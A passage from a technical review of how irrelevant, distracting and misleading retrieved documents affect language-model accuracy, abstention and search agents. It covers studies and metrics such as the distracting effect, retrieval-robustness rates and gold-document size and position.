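Joren and colleagues found the opposite effect in 2024. With retrieved documents, abstentions fell from 84.1 to 52 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 100 to 18.6 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Some of this drop was appropriate, because many of the retrieved texts contained the answer. Claude and Gemini already abstained on most questions without documents, so their rates had little room to rise. The models in *DeclineCraft* abstained much less often without documents, because about half of their responses were attempts to answer and almost another third were premise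 denials. Both results can be right, and neither shows that documents generally make models more or less cautious.

Wang, Ma and Kumar (2025), in *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, tested Gemini 1.5 Pro on groups of Wikipedia pages with no relevant page among them. They instructed the model to report when it could not find the answer, but it answered 54.3 percent of the time. Adding up to eight worked examples, half of them showing a correct abstention, did not significantly improve the result. Wang and colleagues call these answers false, but they seem to have counted any answer as a failure, so some may have been correct answers from memory.

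How often models abstain depends heavily on the kind of distractor. Franzone and colleagues gave four models ten legal passages without the answer and told them to use only those passages. The models correctly abstained 95.0 percent of the time when the passages were random, 74.0 percent when BM25, a standard keyword search method, chose them, and 73.8 percent when Nomic, which searches by meaning, chose them. An experimenter who used only random passages would have concluded that these models almost never answer without evidence. The 95 percent also partly reflects a general reluctance to answer, because the same models attempted an answer only 81.2 percent of the time when they had the gold passage alone.

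A model that abstains may still know the answer. In *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B abstained on 80.6 percent of ordinary questions when an irrelevant English paragraph came before them, and Qwen-2.5-3B abstained on 99.8 percent. The models seemed to treat the question as a reading exercise and to report that the passage did not contain the answer. This is one way a distractor-only score can fall below the closed-book score.

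Amiraz and colleagues found stronger evidence that a model can store answers it doesn't give. When no relevant passage was in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B answered 39.8 percent of TriviaQA questions correctly. They then trained it on 800 Natural Questions examples with highly distracting passages. Half of the examples had no relevant passage, but the model was still trained to give the right answer. Its score on TriviaQA rose to 68.9 percent. Training on 800 questions from another dataset can hardly have added that many answers, so most of them must already have been stored in the model.

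### Measuring how distracting a passage is

Counting outcomes describes a model's behaviour over many questions. Amiraz and colleagues wanted a number for a single passage. Their measure, the distracting effect, is the probability that the model does not abstain when an irrelevant passage is all it has:

DE = 1 − p(NO-RESPONSE | question, passage)

The calculation has four steps:

1. The prompt contains the question and one irrelevant passage. It tells the model to respond with "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage does not contain the answer, and not to use its own knowledge.
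2. The experimenter adds "NO-RESPONSE" to the end of the prompt as if it were the model's answer.
3. The model processes this text once, without writing anything. This gives the probability that it would have begun its answer with the first token (word or piece of a word) of "NO-RESPONSE".
4. Subtracting that probability from 1 gives the distracting effect.

Suppose the passage describes Katy Perry's show in 2015, and only three first tokens have a real chance: "NO", "Katy" and "Cold" (the start of "Coldplay"). The model gives them raw scores of 2, 4 and 3. To turn a raw score into a probability, one raises *e* to that score and divides by the total for all the tokens:

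p(NO) = e² / (e² + e⁴ + e³) = 7.4 / (7.4 + 54.6 + 20.1) = 0.09

The distracting effect is therefore 0.91. For a passage about the stadium's car park, the scores might be 6, 1 and 3, which gives p(NO) = 0.95 and a distracting effect of 0.05.

The example also shows a weakness of the measure, which counts a correct answer from memory as distraction. Of the 0.91, 0.67 is the probability of starting with "Katy" and 0.24 is the probability of starting with "Cold", the correct answer. An abstention in different words, such as "The passage does not say", also counts as distraction. Amiraz and colleagues found an extreme case in Falcon-3-3B, which often ignored the instruction to abstain and so made almost every passage look highly distracting.

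For this reason they use the measure to rank passages for the same question. They argue that a model that ignores the instruction and answers from memory will do so to a similar extent for every passage, so the ranking won't change. To illustrate, suppose the model answers from memory with probability *m*, whatever the passage, and otherwise is misled by the passage with probability *d*. Then DE = m + (1 − m)d.

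| | Harmless passage (*d* = 0.1) | Tempting passage (*d* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Question the model cannot answer from memory (*m* = 0) | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Question it often answers from memory (*m* = 0.5) | 0.55 | 0.80 |

Within each row, the tempting passage scores higher, as it should. But the harmless passage in the second row scores almost as high as the tempting one in the first, so comparing scores across questions is misleading. Even within a question, the argument depends on *m* being the same for every passage, which may not be true if one passage contains a name or date that makes the right answer easier to recall.

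Amiraz and colleagues use the same cutoffs for every question, calling a passage hard if it scores above 0.8 and weak if it scores below 0.2. When they put one such passage next to the gold document, hard passages lowered the accuracy of seven models by 5.9 to 11.5 points, and weak ones lowered it by 0.5 to 5.4 points.

Their main finding about search is that irrelevant passages near the top of the results are more distracting, on average, than those further down. Adding a reranker, a second model that reorders the results by relevance, increased the average distracting effect in the top positions. They explain this by saying that an irrelevant passage reaches the top because it resembles an answer, and that this resemblance also misleads the model that reads it. One of their test questions was when the series *One Piece* first aired on Cartoon Network. The correct answer is April 2005, but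 the search system returned a passage about a later version that reached the channel in September 2007. This passage had a distracting effect of 1.0 for all seven models.

Two later experiments gave mostly similar results. In *DeclineCraft*, adding both a reranker and automatic rewriting of the search query lowered correct abstention for all 12 models that Thakur and colleagues tested this way. *When Does Selection Replace Extraction?* (2026) tested a model on 209 questions about things that had not come up in a long conversation. When the model received the three best matches from a plain similarity search, it abstained correctly on 63.6 percent of the questions, compared with 48.8 percent when a language model served as reranker. With twenty matches, however, the rate was slightly higher with the reranker than with plain search (53.1 against 47.8 percent). Perhaps a list of twenty contains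 most of the tempting passages either way, so their order matters less.

Searching again can do similar harm. Thakur and colleagues let models ask for up to two more rounds of retrieval when they judged the passages insufficient. Average correct abstention fell from 56.4 to 46.4 percent, while accuracy on the answerable questions barely changed (68.5 to 69.3 percent). GPT-OSS 120B, for instance, first abstained on a question about a new creature, the Sulfur Cube, but after more searching it answered with information about Magma Cubes. The experiment can't show whether the extra passages or the wording of the follow-up prompts caused the drop in abstention.

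### Right answers from insufficient documents

Joren and colleagues examined examples of correct answers on insufficient context and listed eight possible explanations, including plain recall. Recall can't explain every correct answer, since some remained after their closed-book filter. However, a single closed-book attempt will miss some facts that a model recalls only part of the time.

Three of the others involve luck. The question may be yes/no, or it may have few possible answers, such as whether Chvrches or Goodbye Mr. Mackenzie has more members. It may also be ambiguous, and the model may happen to pick the interpretation that the answer key uses.

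In two further cases, the documents supply part of the answer and the model supplies the rest. One question asks which role an actress in the film *Claudine's Return* had played in the television series *Married... with Children*. The context listed the film's actresses but not their television roles. A model might know the role and still fail closed-book because it doesn't know who was in the film. If the list then helps it answer, the model has relied on a document that does not contain the answer and so does not support it.

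The remaining two are questions that need a long chain of reasoning across many lists, and mistakes by one of the judge models. Mistakes alone can't explain the overall result. On the 115 human-labelled cases, roughly 8 percent of the texts that the judge called insufficient were sufficient. If the rate was similar elsewhere, it is far too low to explain correct answers on 35 to 62 percent of the questions whose texts were judged insufficient.

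Joren and colleagues did not report how much each explanation contributes, but the list shows why a distractor-only run can mislead as a check for leaked answers. A model that fails closed-book and succeeds with distractors may have found a leaked answer, guessed, or combined a harmless clue with something it knew.

### Replacing retrieved documents with random ones

*Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, 2021) is the best-known early study to test a whole system with irrelevant documents as a control. The researchers built a RAG system that topped the public leaderboard for ELI5, a dataset of Reddit questions that call for answers of a paragraph or more. They then replaced the paragraphs it retrieved with random ones from Wikipedia, without retraining it.

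ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference answer's wording appears in the same order in the model's answer, barely fell, from 24.42 with retrieved paragraphs to 24.20 with random ones. Human raters preferred the answers written with retrieved paragraphs 40 percent of the time (78 votes) and those written with random paragraphs 33 percent (64 votes), with 27 percent ties. That difference could easily be chance. When the system was set to vary its wording more, raters slightly preferred the answers written with random paragraphs, by 37 to 31 percent.

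Krishna and colleagues concluded that the system was not using its documents, but ROUGE-L scores are weak evidence for this. They showed that repeating the question five times scored 20.0, above the 16.1 of a RAG system. The longest human-written answer scored 21.2, below their own system's 24.4, although raters preferred the human answers by 68 to 14 percent. ROUGE-L ranks answers so badly that it could easily miss a real benefit from the documents. The raters' judgments are better evidence, but the raters found the long answers hard to judge and often did not know the subject.

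The wording of the answers allows a more direct comparison. When the system had the retrieved paragraphs, 52.3 percent of the words in its answers also appeared in those paragraphs. When it had random paragraphs instead, 51.2 percent of the words in its answers appeared in the retrieved paragraphs, which it had not received. So nearly all of the overlap came from common words and the shared topic, with little sign of copying from the documents.

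There are two likely reasons the system could do without its documents. At least 81 percent of a sample of the test questions had a paraphrase in the training data, so the system could have learned what to write during training. The retrieved paragraphs may also have been little better than random ones, since only about one question in ten had a top result from a page that human annotators had marked as relevant. But Krishna and colleagues saw the same pattern on the questions where the search found the right page, so poor retrieval can't be the whole explanation.

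## Why can irrelevant documents be worse than none?

When Krishna and colleagues replaced retrieved paragraphs with random ones, their system did about as well as before. Irrelevant documents can affect search agents much more strongly. A search agent is a language model that writes its own search queries, reads the results and decides whether to search again. In *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), six agents got far fewer questions right when they searched a collection with no supporting documents than when they had no search tool.

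### Searching a collection without the answers

The questions came from BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions that take a long time to research. A typical question gives a string of clues about an unnamed school and asks for its name. To control what the agents could find, the researchers used *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), a version with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Its labels identify the documents that contain each question's answer or other evidence for it. The researchers removed all of these from the search index, leaving irrelevant documents and hard negatives. The search tool still worked normally, so the agents' own queries selected the distractors in this distractor-only run.

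The table gives the percentage of questions that each agent got right in at least one of four attempts.

| Model | Closed-book | Search without supporting documents |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3 | 7.4 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3 | 9.4 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 8.0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7 | 2.8 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5 | 7.0 |
| Average | 26.1 | 6.2 |

Answer leaks can't explain the drop, because a supporting document not labeled as one could only have raised the scores in the last column. Having a search tool doesn't explain it by itself either, since MiniMax M2.5 scored 28.5 points higher on BrowseComp with ordinary search tools than closed-book.

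Counting the best of four attempts affects the size of the fall. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 26.1 percent in four attempts would mean 7.3 percent in one, and 6.2 percent would mean 1.6, so the average fall would be about 6 points per attempt instead of 20. Real attempts at the same question tend to succeed or fail together, so the fall per attempt is probably between 6 and 20 points.

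### What the agents searched for

The researchers think agents guess an answer from parametric knowledge and then search for confirmation. When the agents find none, they drop the guess without finding a better one. The researchers call this "intrinsic knowledge dependence" and looked for signs of it in records of the agents' searches.

They called a query model-originated if its key information first appeared in the model's own reasoning, and retrieval-originated if it first appeared in a search result. For example, if an agent looking for the Super Bowl 50 headliner thinks of Coldplay unprompted and searches for "Coldplay halftime show", the query is model-originated. If it first reads about Chris Martin in a search result and then searches for him, the query is retrieval-originated. For every model, more than half of the queries were model-originated, and the share passed 60 percent in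 later rounds.

This shows that the agents often followed their own ideas, but those ideas weren't necessarily remembered answers. A model can also produce a new name by reasoning from the clues, as a human researcher would. The rise in later rounds may partly come from failed searches, which leave an agent with nothing in the documents to follow up.

The researchers also measured how often agents used the supporting evidence they had retrieved, counting it as used if it appeared in the model's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds. The rate was 32.2 percent for DeepSeek v3.2, 31.5 for Kimi-K2.5, 30.8 for MiniMax M2.5 and 24.7 for GLM-5.1. This may understate the true rate, because an agent might return to a document later, or have no reason to mention one that repeats something it already knows.

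A separate experiment suggests that a large part of the problem is getting the evidence into the model's context. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) put the gold page at the top of an agent's first search results. The agents saw only a title and a short preview, and often didn't open the page. When the researchers put the decisive passage directly into the prompt, accuracy was 51.0 points higher for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 points higher for Nemotron than with an uninformative passage. These tests covered only about 25 questions per agent, all of which the agent had previously got wrong.

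### Questions about the last 90 days

The researchers then built a benchmark, also called LiveBrowseComp, on which memory should be of little use. While SeedRG does this by renaming the entities in old questions, LiveBrowseComp has 335 new questions written by people. Each depends on a fact published in the 90 days before the benchmark was made, taken from records of news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports or earthquakes. The researchers left out widely reported events because a model might learn about them quickly through later training.

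Every model scored below 2 percent closed-book. With search, the 11 models scored between 28.0 and 43.2 percent, averaged over four attempts, compared with 51.4 to 77.3 percent on BrowseComp. The paper gives the drop as 25 to 40 points, but its table shows drops from 13.8 points (DeepSeek v3.2) to 35.8 points (Seed 2.0), averaging 28.6. DeepSeek v3.2 rose from last place on BrowseComp to sixth.

The drop would be weak evidence about memory if the new questions were harder. The researchers therefore had people attempt questions from both benchmarks using only web search. Participants solved 30 percent of the BrowseComp questions and 31 percent of the new ones, in similar amounts of time. This is good evidence that the questions are about equally hard for people, although agents may have more trouble than people with recent, obscure web pages.

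Recalled answers probably can't account for the whole drop. GLM 5.0 answered 21.3 percent of the earlier questions closed-book, even with four attempts. Losing all of those answers would lower its search score by at most 21.3 points, but the score fell by 30.5. Some of the rest may come from partial knowledge. A model that can't recall the answer may still know which towns or events to search for, and it has fewer such leads on recent events.

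### Two standards for the same fall

We can't judge whether the agents in the blocked search behaved badly without knowing what they should have done. Suppose a model can recall that Coldplay headlined the Super Bowl 50 halftime show, but its searches return only passages about the 2015 and 2017 shows.

One standard is that retrieval should never make a model perform worse than it does closed-book. By this standard, the model should disregard the passages and answer "Coldplay". *LiveBrowseComp* takes this view, stating that a robust agent should "preserve a plausible answer when search fails to find support".

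The other standard is that a grounded model should decline to answer without support from the documents, even if it remembers the answer. *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) trains search agents this way. When the supporting passage has been deleted, the agent gains a point for abstaining and loses points for any answer, including a correct one from memory.

| What a model that was right closed-book does with only distractors | Retrieval should do no harm | No answer without support |
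|---|---|---|
| Gives the right answer from memory | Pass | Fail |
| Abstains | Fail | Pass |
| Gives a wrong answer | Fail | Fail |

Wrong answers fail by both standards, so it matters how much of the fall comes from them and how much from abstention. *LiveBrowseComp* doesn't report the two separately. Its judge model marks a response without a final answer as incorrect.

Abstention is a plausible explanation for the lower scores, because the prompts differed in how they treated uncertainty. The closed-book prompt instructed models to make their "best educated guess" when uncertain, while the default search prompt instructed them to gather evidence from several sources and "avoid unsupported speculation". A model that followed both instructions would guess less in the search run and score lower, even if it made no errors. Abstention can't be the full explanation, because agents that ran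 out of steps or space got another message requesting a final answer. The Kimi models' scores also fell, although they had a different search prompt.

Earlier results have the same ambiguity. In *RAGGED*, Hsia, Shaikh and colleagues (2024) looked at questions for which the search had found no gold passage. On Natural Questions and HotpotQA, almost all models scored lower with the retrieved passages than with none. But Hsia and colleagues say this is unsurprising, because the prompt told the models to answer "based on the context". The exceptions were two FLAN models, which scored higher with the passages. They may have been better at using clues in the passages, some of which came from the same Wikipedia page as the gold passage.

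Other experiments do separate abstentions from errors, and the balance varies widely between models. Pagadala and colleagues gave four models BrowseComp-Plus questions with documents that were on topic but did not contain the answer. Nemotron abstained in 0.6 percent of its responses, gpt-oss in 31.9 percent, Qwen3.5 in 41.8 percent and Gemma in 57.8 percent. With no documents, Gemma had abstained in only 8.5 percent and Qwen3.5 in 2.0 percent, so irrelevant documents greatly increased abstention for both. These figures can't be applied directly to *LiveBrowseComp*, because they cover only questions that each model had got wrong closed-book, and most of the prompts also included a suggested wrong answer. But they show that a fall in accuracy could be mostly abstention for one model and almost entirely error for another.

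Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, ran a test closer to the blocked search. They deleted the gold articles from a search index of Wikipedia, along with any other passage that contained the answer string. They ran five of their agents with a basic prompt, then again with an added instruction to answer "unknown" if the search results didn't support an answer. These are the results for four of the five on 257 Natural Questions items, in percent. The remaining attempts produced no usable answer.

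| Model | Prompt | Abstained | Wrong | Right from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Basic | 21.4 | 69.6 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | With added sentence | 33.5 | 59.9 | 5.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Basic | 15.6 | 50.6 | 14.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | With added sentence | 24.9 | 48.6 | 9.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Basic | 0.8 | 35.0 | 35.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | With added sentence | 11.3 | 30.0 | 31.1 |
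| Claude Opus 5.5 | Basic | 0.4 | 52.9 | 41.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | With added sentence | 21.4 | 50.6 | 22.2 |

With the basic prompt, all four models gave wrong answers far more often than they abstained, though the error rates are somewhat too high because string matching rejects some correct answers. The two standards also conflict in the Opus 5.5 results. The added sentence raised abstention by 21 points, which is an improvement if a model should never answer without support, but it lowered correct answers by 19 points and wrong answers by only 2.

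Distractors can seem to support a wrong answer, whereas the researchers had removed everything that supported the right one. This is likely why an instruction to be careful would mainly suppress correct answers. A model that checks for evidence would withhold "Coldplay" but still answer "Katy Perry".

How cautious a model should be depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ. If the model has probability *p* of being right, answering earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, which beats abstaining only if p > λ/(1 + λ). The model should therefore answer only if it is more than 50 percent sure when λ is 1, or more than 80 percent sure when λ is 4. This rule is a compromise between the two standards, since it allows a confident answer from memory.

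Plain accuracy sets λ to 0, so any guess is worth making. Yang and colleagues found that training with such a reward quickly reduced abstention. When they deleted the supporting passage, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 47 percent of questions before training and on 3 to 14 percent after 100 steps or fewer. If an agent has had this kind of training, errors probably account for a larger share of its fall.

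### How distractors cause errors

One reason irrelevant documents can be worse than none is that the model may take its answer from them. Chandradevan and colleagues found that 65 percent of wrong answers contained words copied from an irrelevant passage. This is consistent with the distracting effect, a measure of how likely such a passage is to make a model give an answer.

In another version of the test, the search tool replaced the irrelevant passages with a message saying that it had found no reliable results and that the index might not contain the information. Qwen3-32B's wrong answers on Natural Questions fell from 69.6 to 0.4 percent, and it abstained almost every time. The gold articles were missing in both cases, so most of its errors depended on having passages to read. Opus 5.5's wrong answers fell only from 52.9 to 46.3 percent. It mostly kept answering from memory, which was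 probably the source of many of its errors.

Distractors can also stop an agent from finding better documents. Yang and colleagues added passages with a false answer to a collection that still contained the true source. With eight versions of the same false claim, an agent called Search-R1 made about 1.9 searches per question instead of 2.5. The three agents studied in detail reached the true source in 53 to 72 percent of attempts with one false passage and 20 to 31 percent with eight. With eight false passages, agents switched from a right answer to the false one 25 to 34 percent of the time if they had found the true source and 70 to 85 percent of the time if they hadn't. These passages were deliberately false, but a hard negative that seems to answer the question could end a search early in the same way.

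Small models may have a more basic problem with documents, whether or not they are relevant. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) took questions that each model had answered correctly closed-book and asked them again with retrieved passages. Qwen2.5-7B lost 51 percent of its correct answers, and still lost 42 percent when one of the passages contained the answer. Some of this loss would probably occur on a second attempt even without passages, since Pandey selected questions that the model had just got right and then required an exact match.

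Pandey's results also suggest that instructions to use the documents aren't the main cause of the drop in small models. On a separate set of 200 questions, Qwen2.5-3B scored 19.5 percent with no documents and 12.0 percent when told to answer from the retrieved passages. Allowing it to rely on its own knowledge raised the score only to 12.5 percent.

### Measuring retrieval robustness

Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, turned the first standard into a set of metrics. They start from an earlier definition, by Yoran and colleagues, which requires that irrelevant context "should not hurt model performance". Let f(q, k, o) be the model's score on question *q* with *k* retrieved documents in order *o*, and let f(q, 0) be its closed-book score. The three metrics are:

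- No-degradation rate: the share of runs with documents in which f(q, k, o) ≥ f(q, 0).
- Retrieval size robustness: the share of runs in which the score is at least as high as with every smaller number of documents in the same order. The smallest size is left out because it has nothing to compare with.
- Retrieval order robustness: the average of 1 − 2σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the score when the same documents appear in different orders.

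Suppose a model answers a question correctly closed-book, correctly with 5 documents, wrongly with 10 and correctly with 25. Two of the three runs with documents match the closed-book score, so the no-degradation rate is 2/3. The run with 10 documents did worse than the run with 5, but the run with 25 did at least as well as both smaller runs, so size robustness is 1/2. If the model answers correctly in two of three orderings of the 10 documents, σ is 0.47 and order robustness for that size is 0.06.

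Cao and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 1,891 questions from five datasets, with 5 to 100 documents per question. Averaged over the datasets, every model scored above 75 percent on every metric. The models did worse on customer-support questions that called for long answers, where size robustness was about 47 percent in a check on 50 questions.

A no-degradation rate above 75 percent doesn't rule out a large loss of accuracy. If answers are graded only as right or wrong, a question lowers the rate only when the model gets it right closed-book and wrong with documents. A model that answers 20 percent of questions correctly closed-book therefore can't score below 80 percent, even if it gets all of those wrong with documents. In the blocked-search test, agents answered an average of 26.1 percent of questions correctly closed-book and 6.2 percent with search,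 so their answers got worse on between 19.9 and 26.1 percent of questions. Their no-degradation rate would be 74 to 80 percent, even though they lost about three quarters of their score.

Cao and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that a model that is always wrong would get a perfect score on all three metrics. They therefore also report the geometric mean of the three metrics multiplied by accuracy. Reporting the no-degradation rate for only the questions the model got right closed-book would also help. Because the metrics use only correctness, an appropriate abstention counts as damage whenever the closed-book answer was right.

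### Irrelevant and misleading documents

Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Worse than Zero-shot?*, reported much worse results with a benchmark called RAGuard. It has 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates that the fact-checking organization PolitiFact had rated. The model must say whether each claim is true or false, and the documents are Reddit posts. All eight models did worse with retrieved posts than with none. The table shows accuracy in percent for four of them.

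| Model | No documents | One retrieved post | Five retrieved posts | Misleading posts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.3 | 64.8 | 65.9 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5 | 70.1 | 68.6 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 70.0 | 66.9 | 57.8 | 38.3 |
| o4-mini | 63.7 | 62.8 | 63.1 | 33.4 |

The contrast probably comes mainly from the documents. Cao and colleagues mostly used Wikipedia and the passage collections that came with their datasets, and their search systems often found the answer. In RAGuard, only 16 percent of the posts are labelled as supporting the correct verdict, while 11 percent are misleading and 72 percent are unrelated. When the model was given five retrieved posts, at least one was misleading for 45 percent of the claims. The task matters too, because a model with only two options is wrong whenever a post makes it switch from a correct verdict.

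With ordinary retrieval, the two sets of results are more compatible than they look. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 4.4 points with one retrieved post, which is consistent with a no-degradation rate as high as 95.6 percent. Accuracy fell much further when the models saw only misleading posts. All eight then scored below 50 percent, worse than random guessing, even though the prompt warned them that the context might be unrelated or wrong. Some of these posts resemble the Super Bowl passages about the wrong year. In one example, the model treated a post about the start of the Covid pandemic as evidence against a claim about 2010.

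Part of that collapse comes from how the posts were labelled, though. Zeng and colleagues called a post misleading if GPT-4 gave the wrong verdict after reading it. This selects posts that fool language models, but it can also select claims that GPT-4 would have got wrong without any post. Only 788 of the claims have a misleading post, so the last column covers a smaller and possibly harder set of claims than the first. Testing the models on those 788 claims without documents would show how much of the collapse the posts caused.

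## Does the size of the gold document matter?

Distractors can lower a model's accuracy even when the gold document is in the prompt, and the drop depends partly on the gold document's length. Bianchi and colleagues, whose study supplied the Super Bowl question, found that models often miss a short gold document among distractors, although they answer well from the same document alone. Their paper, *Hidden in the Haystack* (first titled *Lost in the Haystack*), is named after needle-in-a-haystack tests, in which researchers hide a fact in a long text and ask a model about it.

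Needle-in-a-haystack tests usually vary the haystack's length or the needle's position. Bianchi and colleagues kept the haystack the same and varied the needle's size and position.

### Three gold documents for each question

The experiment used 250 questions from each of three datasets: CARDBiomedBench (biomedical research), Natural Questions, and NuminaMath1.5 (mathematics problems with solutions). Each question had a small, a medium and a large gold document. The small document contains just enough text to answer the question, and each larger one adds relevant text to the previous one. In the Super Bowl example, the small document only names the performers, and the larger ones add more of the surrounding text.

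The mathematics set shows the difference most clearly. Each problem comes with a final answer, a written solution and a long reasoning transcript by the model DeepSeek-R1. For a very simple invented problem, the three gold documents would look roughly like this:

| Size | Content |
|---|---|
| Small | The answer to "What is the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100?" is 5050. |
| Medium | The same, plus a solution: the numbers form 50 pairs that each add up to 101, and 50 × 101 = 5050. |
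| Large | The same, plus up to 5,000 tokens of reasoning, in which the model tries the pairing, checks it against a formula and arrives at 5050 again. |

Every question also had about 20,000 tokens of distractors, or roughly 15,000 words. For the biomedical questions, the distractors came from a working search system at the US National Institutes of Health that searches government web pages and databases of genes and mutations. The Natural Questions distractors came from an existing benchmark for long prompts, and the mathematics distractors were solutions to other problems in the dataset.

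Bianchi and colleagues kept the distractors in the same order and moved the gold document through five positions (six for Natural Questions and mathematics), from before the first distractor to after the last. They ran every combination of size and position on seven models: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite, and three Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. This came to about 89,000 prompts, not counting controls.

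### The gold-only run as a ceiling

The gold-only run gives a ceiling for the full run, because distractors can't be the reason for failures that occur without them.

On the biomedical set, the gold-only scores were 96 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 100 percent for GPT-4o and Llama 405B. Bianchi and colleagues describe gold-only performance as near perfect for gold documents of every size, and closed-book and distractor-only performance as poor. These controls suggest that even the small gold documents were enough to answer the questions, that the models mostly needed them, and that the distractors rarely revealed the answers.

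On Natural Questions, four models scored between 70 and 86 percent with the gold document alone, so "near perfect" doesn't describe their results. If a model scores 75 percent in the gold-only run and 65 percent in the full run, it loses 10 points to the distractors, not the 35 points found by subtracting its full-run score from 100.

The scoring may explain some of the gold-only failures. A Natural Questions answer had to contain a reference answer almost word for word, so a correct paraphrase would fail. This should lower the gold-only and full scores about equally, without changing the gap between them much. Some gold documents may also be inadequate, or the model may abstain because the text answers the question only indirectly. Reading a sample of the failed answers would show which of these causes matters most.

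Gold size can also matter less when a model's score with the gold document alone is close to its closed-book score. Bianchi and colleagues found that position made less difference on Natural Questions than on the other two datasets, and suggested that general knowledge may be more resilient. They also pointed to its easier questions and higher closed-book scores, which may be enough to explain the result. If a model scores 50 percent with no documents and 80 percent with the gold document alone, a badly placed gold document can lower its score by about 30 points, or more if the distractors also make it miss questions it can answer without documents. On a biomedical dataset where the two scores are 5 and 100 percent, the drop can be 95 points. Dividing the drop by the gap between the two scores would allow a fairer comparison between datasets than using the drop in points.

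The gold-only score isn't a strict upper limit on the full-run score. The model may answer a few questions correctly only in the full run, either because a distractor supplies background that the gold document lacks or by chance. Comparing the runs question by question would reveal these cases, which an average hides.

### Smaller documents, larger losses

The table gives the percentage of biomedical questions that three models answered correctly, averaged over the five positions.

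| Model | Gold-only | Small gold among distractors | Large gold among distractors | Loss with small gold | Loss with large gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96 | 48 | 73 | 48 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 77 | 98 | 23 | 2 |
| Llama 405B | 100 | 74 | 92 | 26 | 8 |

Gemini scored 62 percent with the medium documents, between its other two results. Average accuracy rose with the size of the gold document for every model and on all three datasets.

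Bianchi and colleagues say that large gold documents bring models close to their gold-only scores. This is true of GPT-4o and roughly true of Llama 405B, but Gemini still fell 23 points short.

Gemini's closed-book score on these questions doesn't depend on the size of the gold document, so these differences carry over to its context gain, which is 25 points higher with large documents than with small ones. Two benchmarks could therefore give the same model very different context gains just because one supplies whole pages and the other single sentences.

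The gold document's position made an even larger difference. With a small gold document, Gemini scored 94 percent when the document came first and 33 percent when it came near the end. With a large one, its score fell only from 84 to 65 percent. The 61-point fall is far larger than the sampling error, which is about 5 points either way for a score of 33 percent on 250 questions.

With the small document, Gemini's accuracy dropped sharply once any substantial amount of distractor text came before the document, and changed much less after that. Gemini averaged 48 percent over five positions, with 94 at the first and 33 at one of the later ones, so the other three must have averaged about 38. With the large document, the same calculation gives about 72 percent for the positions in between, a much gentler decline.

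Bianchi and colleagues measure the effect of position by the range, a model's best score at any position minus its worst. On the mathematics set, Gemini's range was 72 points with small gold documents and 20 with large ones. Even if position had no effect, chance would produce some range. With six positions and 250 questions at each, this range would average at most about 8 points, and probably less because the questions are the same at every position. Both of Gemini's ranges are well above that.

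### Did the models fail to find the evidence?

Bianchi and colleagues believe that models have trouble locating small gold documents. They suggest that a larger document attracts more of a model's attention because it contributes more text related to the question. The controls support the first claim in several ways.

The gold-only run shows that the small document is sufficient and that the model can use it. The closed-book and distractor-only runs suggest that the correct answers in the full run mostly depend on the gold document. The losses must therefore come from handling the gold document and the distractors together.

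Gemini scored 94 percent when the small gold document came first, almost the same as its gold-only score, so the 20,000 tokens of distractors that followed did little harm. But it missed most of the answers when the same document came later in the same prompt, with the same distractors.

At the first position, the small document also did better than the large one, by 94 to 84 percent. If large documents helped mainly by explaining the answer better, they should have helped there too. They helped only where the document was hard to find. (The large document's lower score may partly come from the grading. GPT-4o graded the biomedical answers out of 3 and passed those with at least 2, but the instructions took off half a point for harmless irrelevant information. A close answer worth 2 points would fail if it included one extra detail, and a large document offers more details to include.)

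In the mathematics set, a model given the small gold document only has to find the sentence that repeats the question and copy the answer that follows. It doesn't have to solve the problem, so failure to solve it can't explain why Gemini's accuracy varied by 72 points with the position of that sentence.

But a model can find a passage and still fail to use it. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B could recite the evidence exactly for 970 of 1,000 exam problems padded with irrelevant text to 30,000 tokens. Its accuracy was still 24.2 percent lower than on the short versions. Prompt length alone can't explain Gemini's results, because the prompt was equally long wherever the gold document was. Still, Gemini might have found a gold document late in the prompt and given it too little weight. Asking the model to quote the relevant sentence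 before answering would help distinguish failing to find the document from failing to use it, although it might also make the model search more carefully.

The biomedical and Natural Questions prompts also complicate the comparison of positions because they put the question before the documents. The first document is next to the question, while the last is about 20,000 tokens away. A model might do badly with late documents because of their distance from the question rather than their position in the prompt.

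The mathematics prompt gives the question at both the start and the end, because models did extremely badly in every configuration without the repetition. Even with it, they did worse when a small gold document came later in the prompt, so distance from the question can't be the whole explanation. But the benefit of repeating the question suggests that its placement matters a lot, and repeating it in the biomedical prompt might reduce the 61-point drop.

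### Gold share and repeated answers

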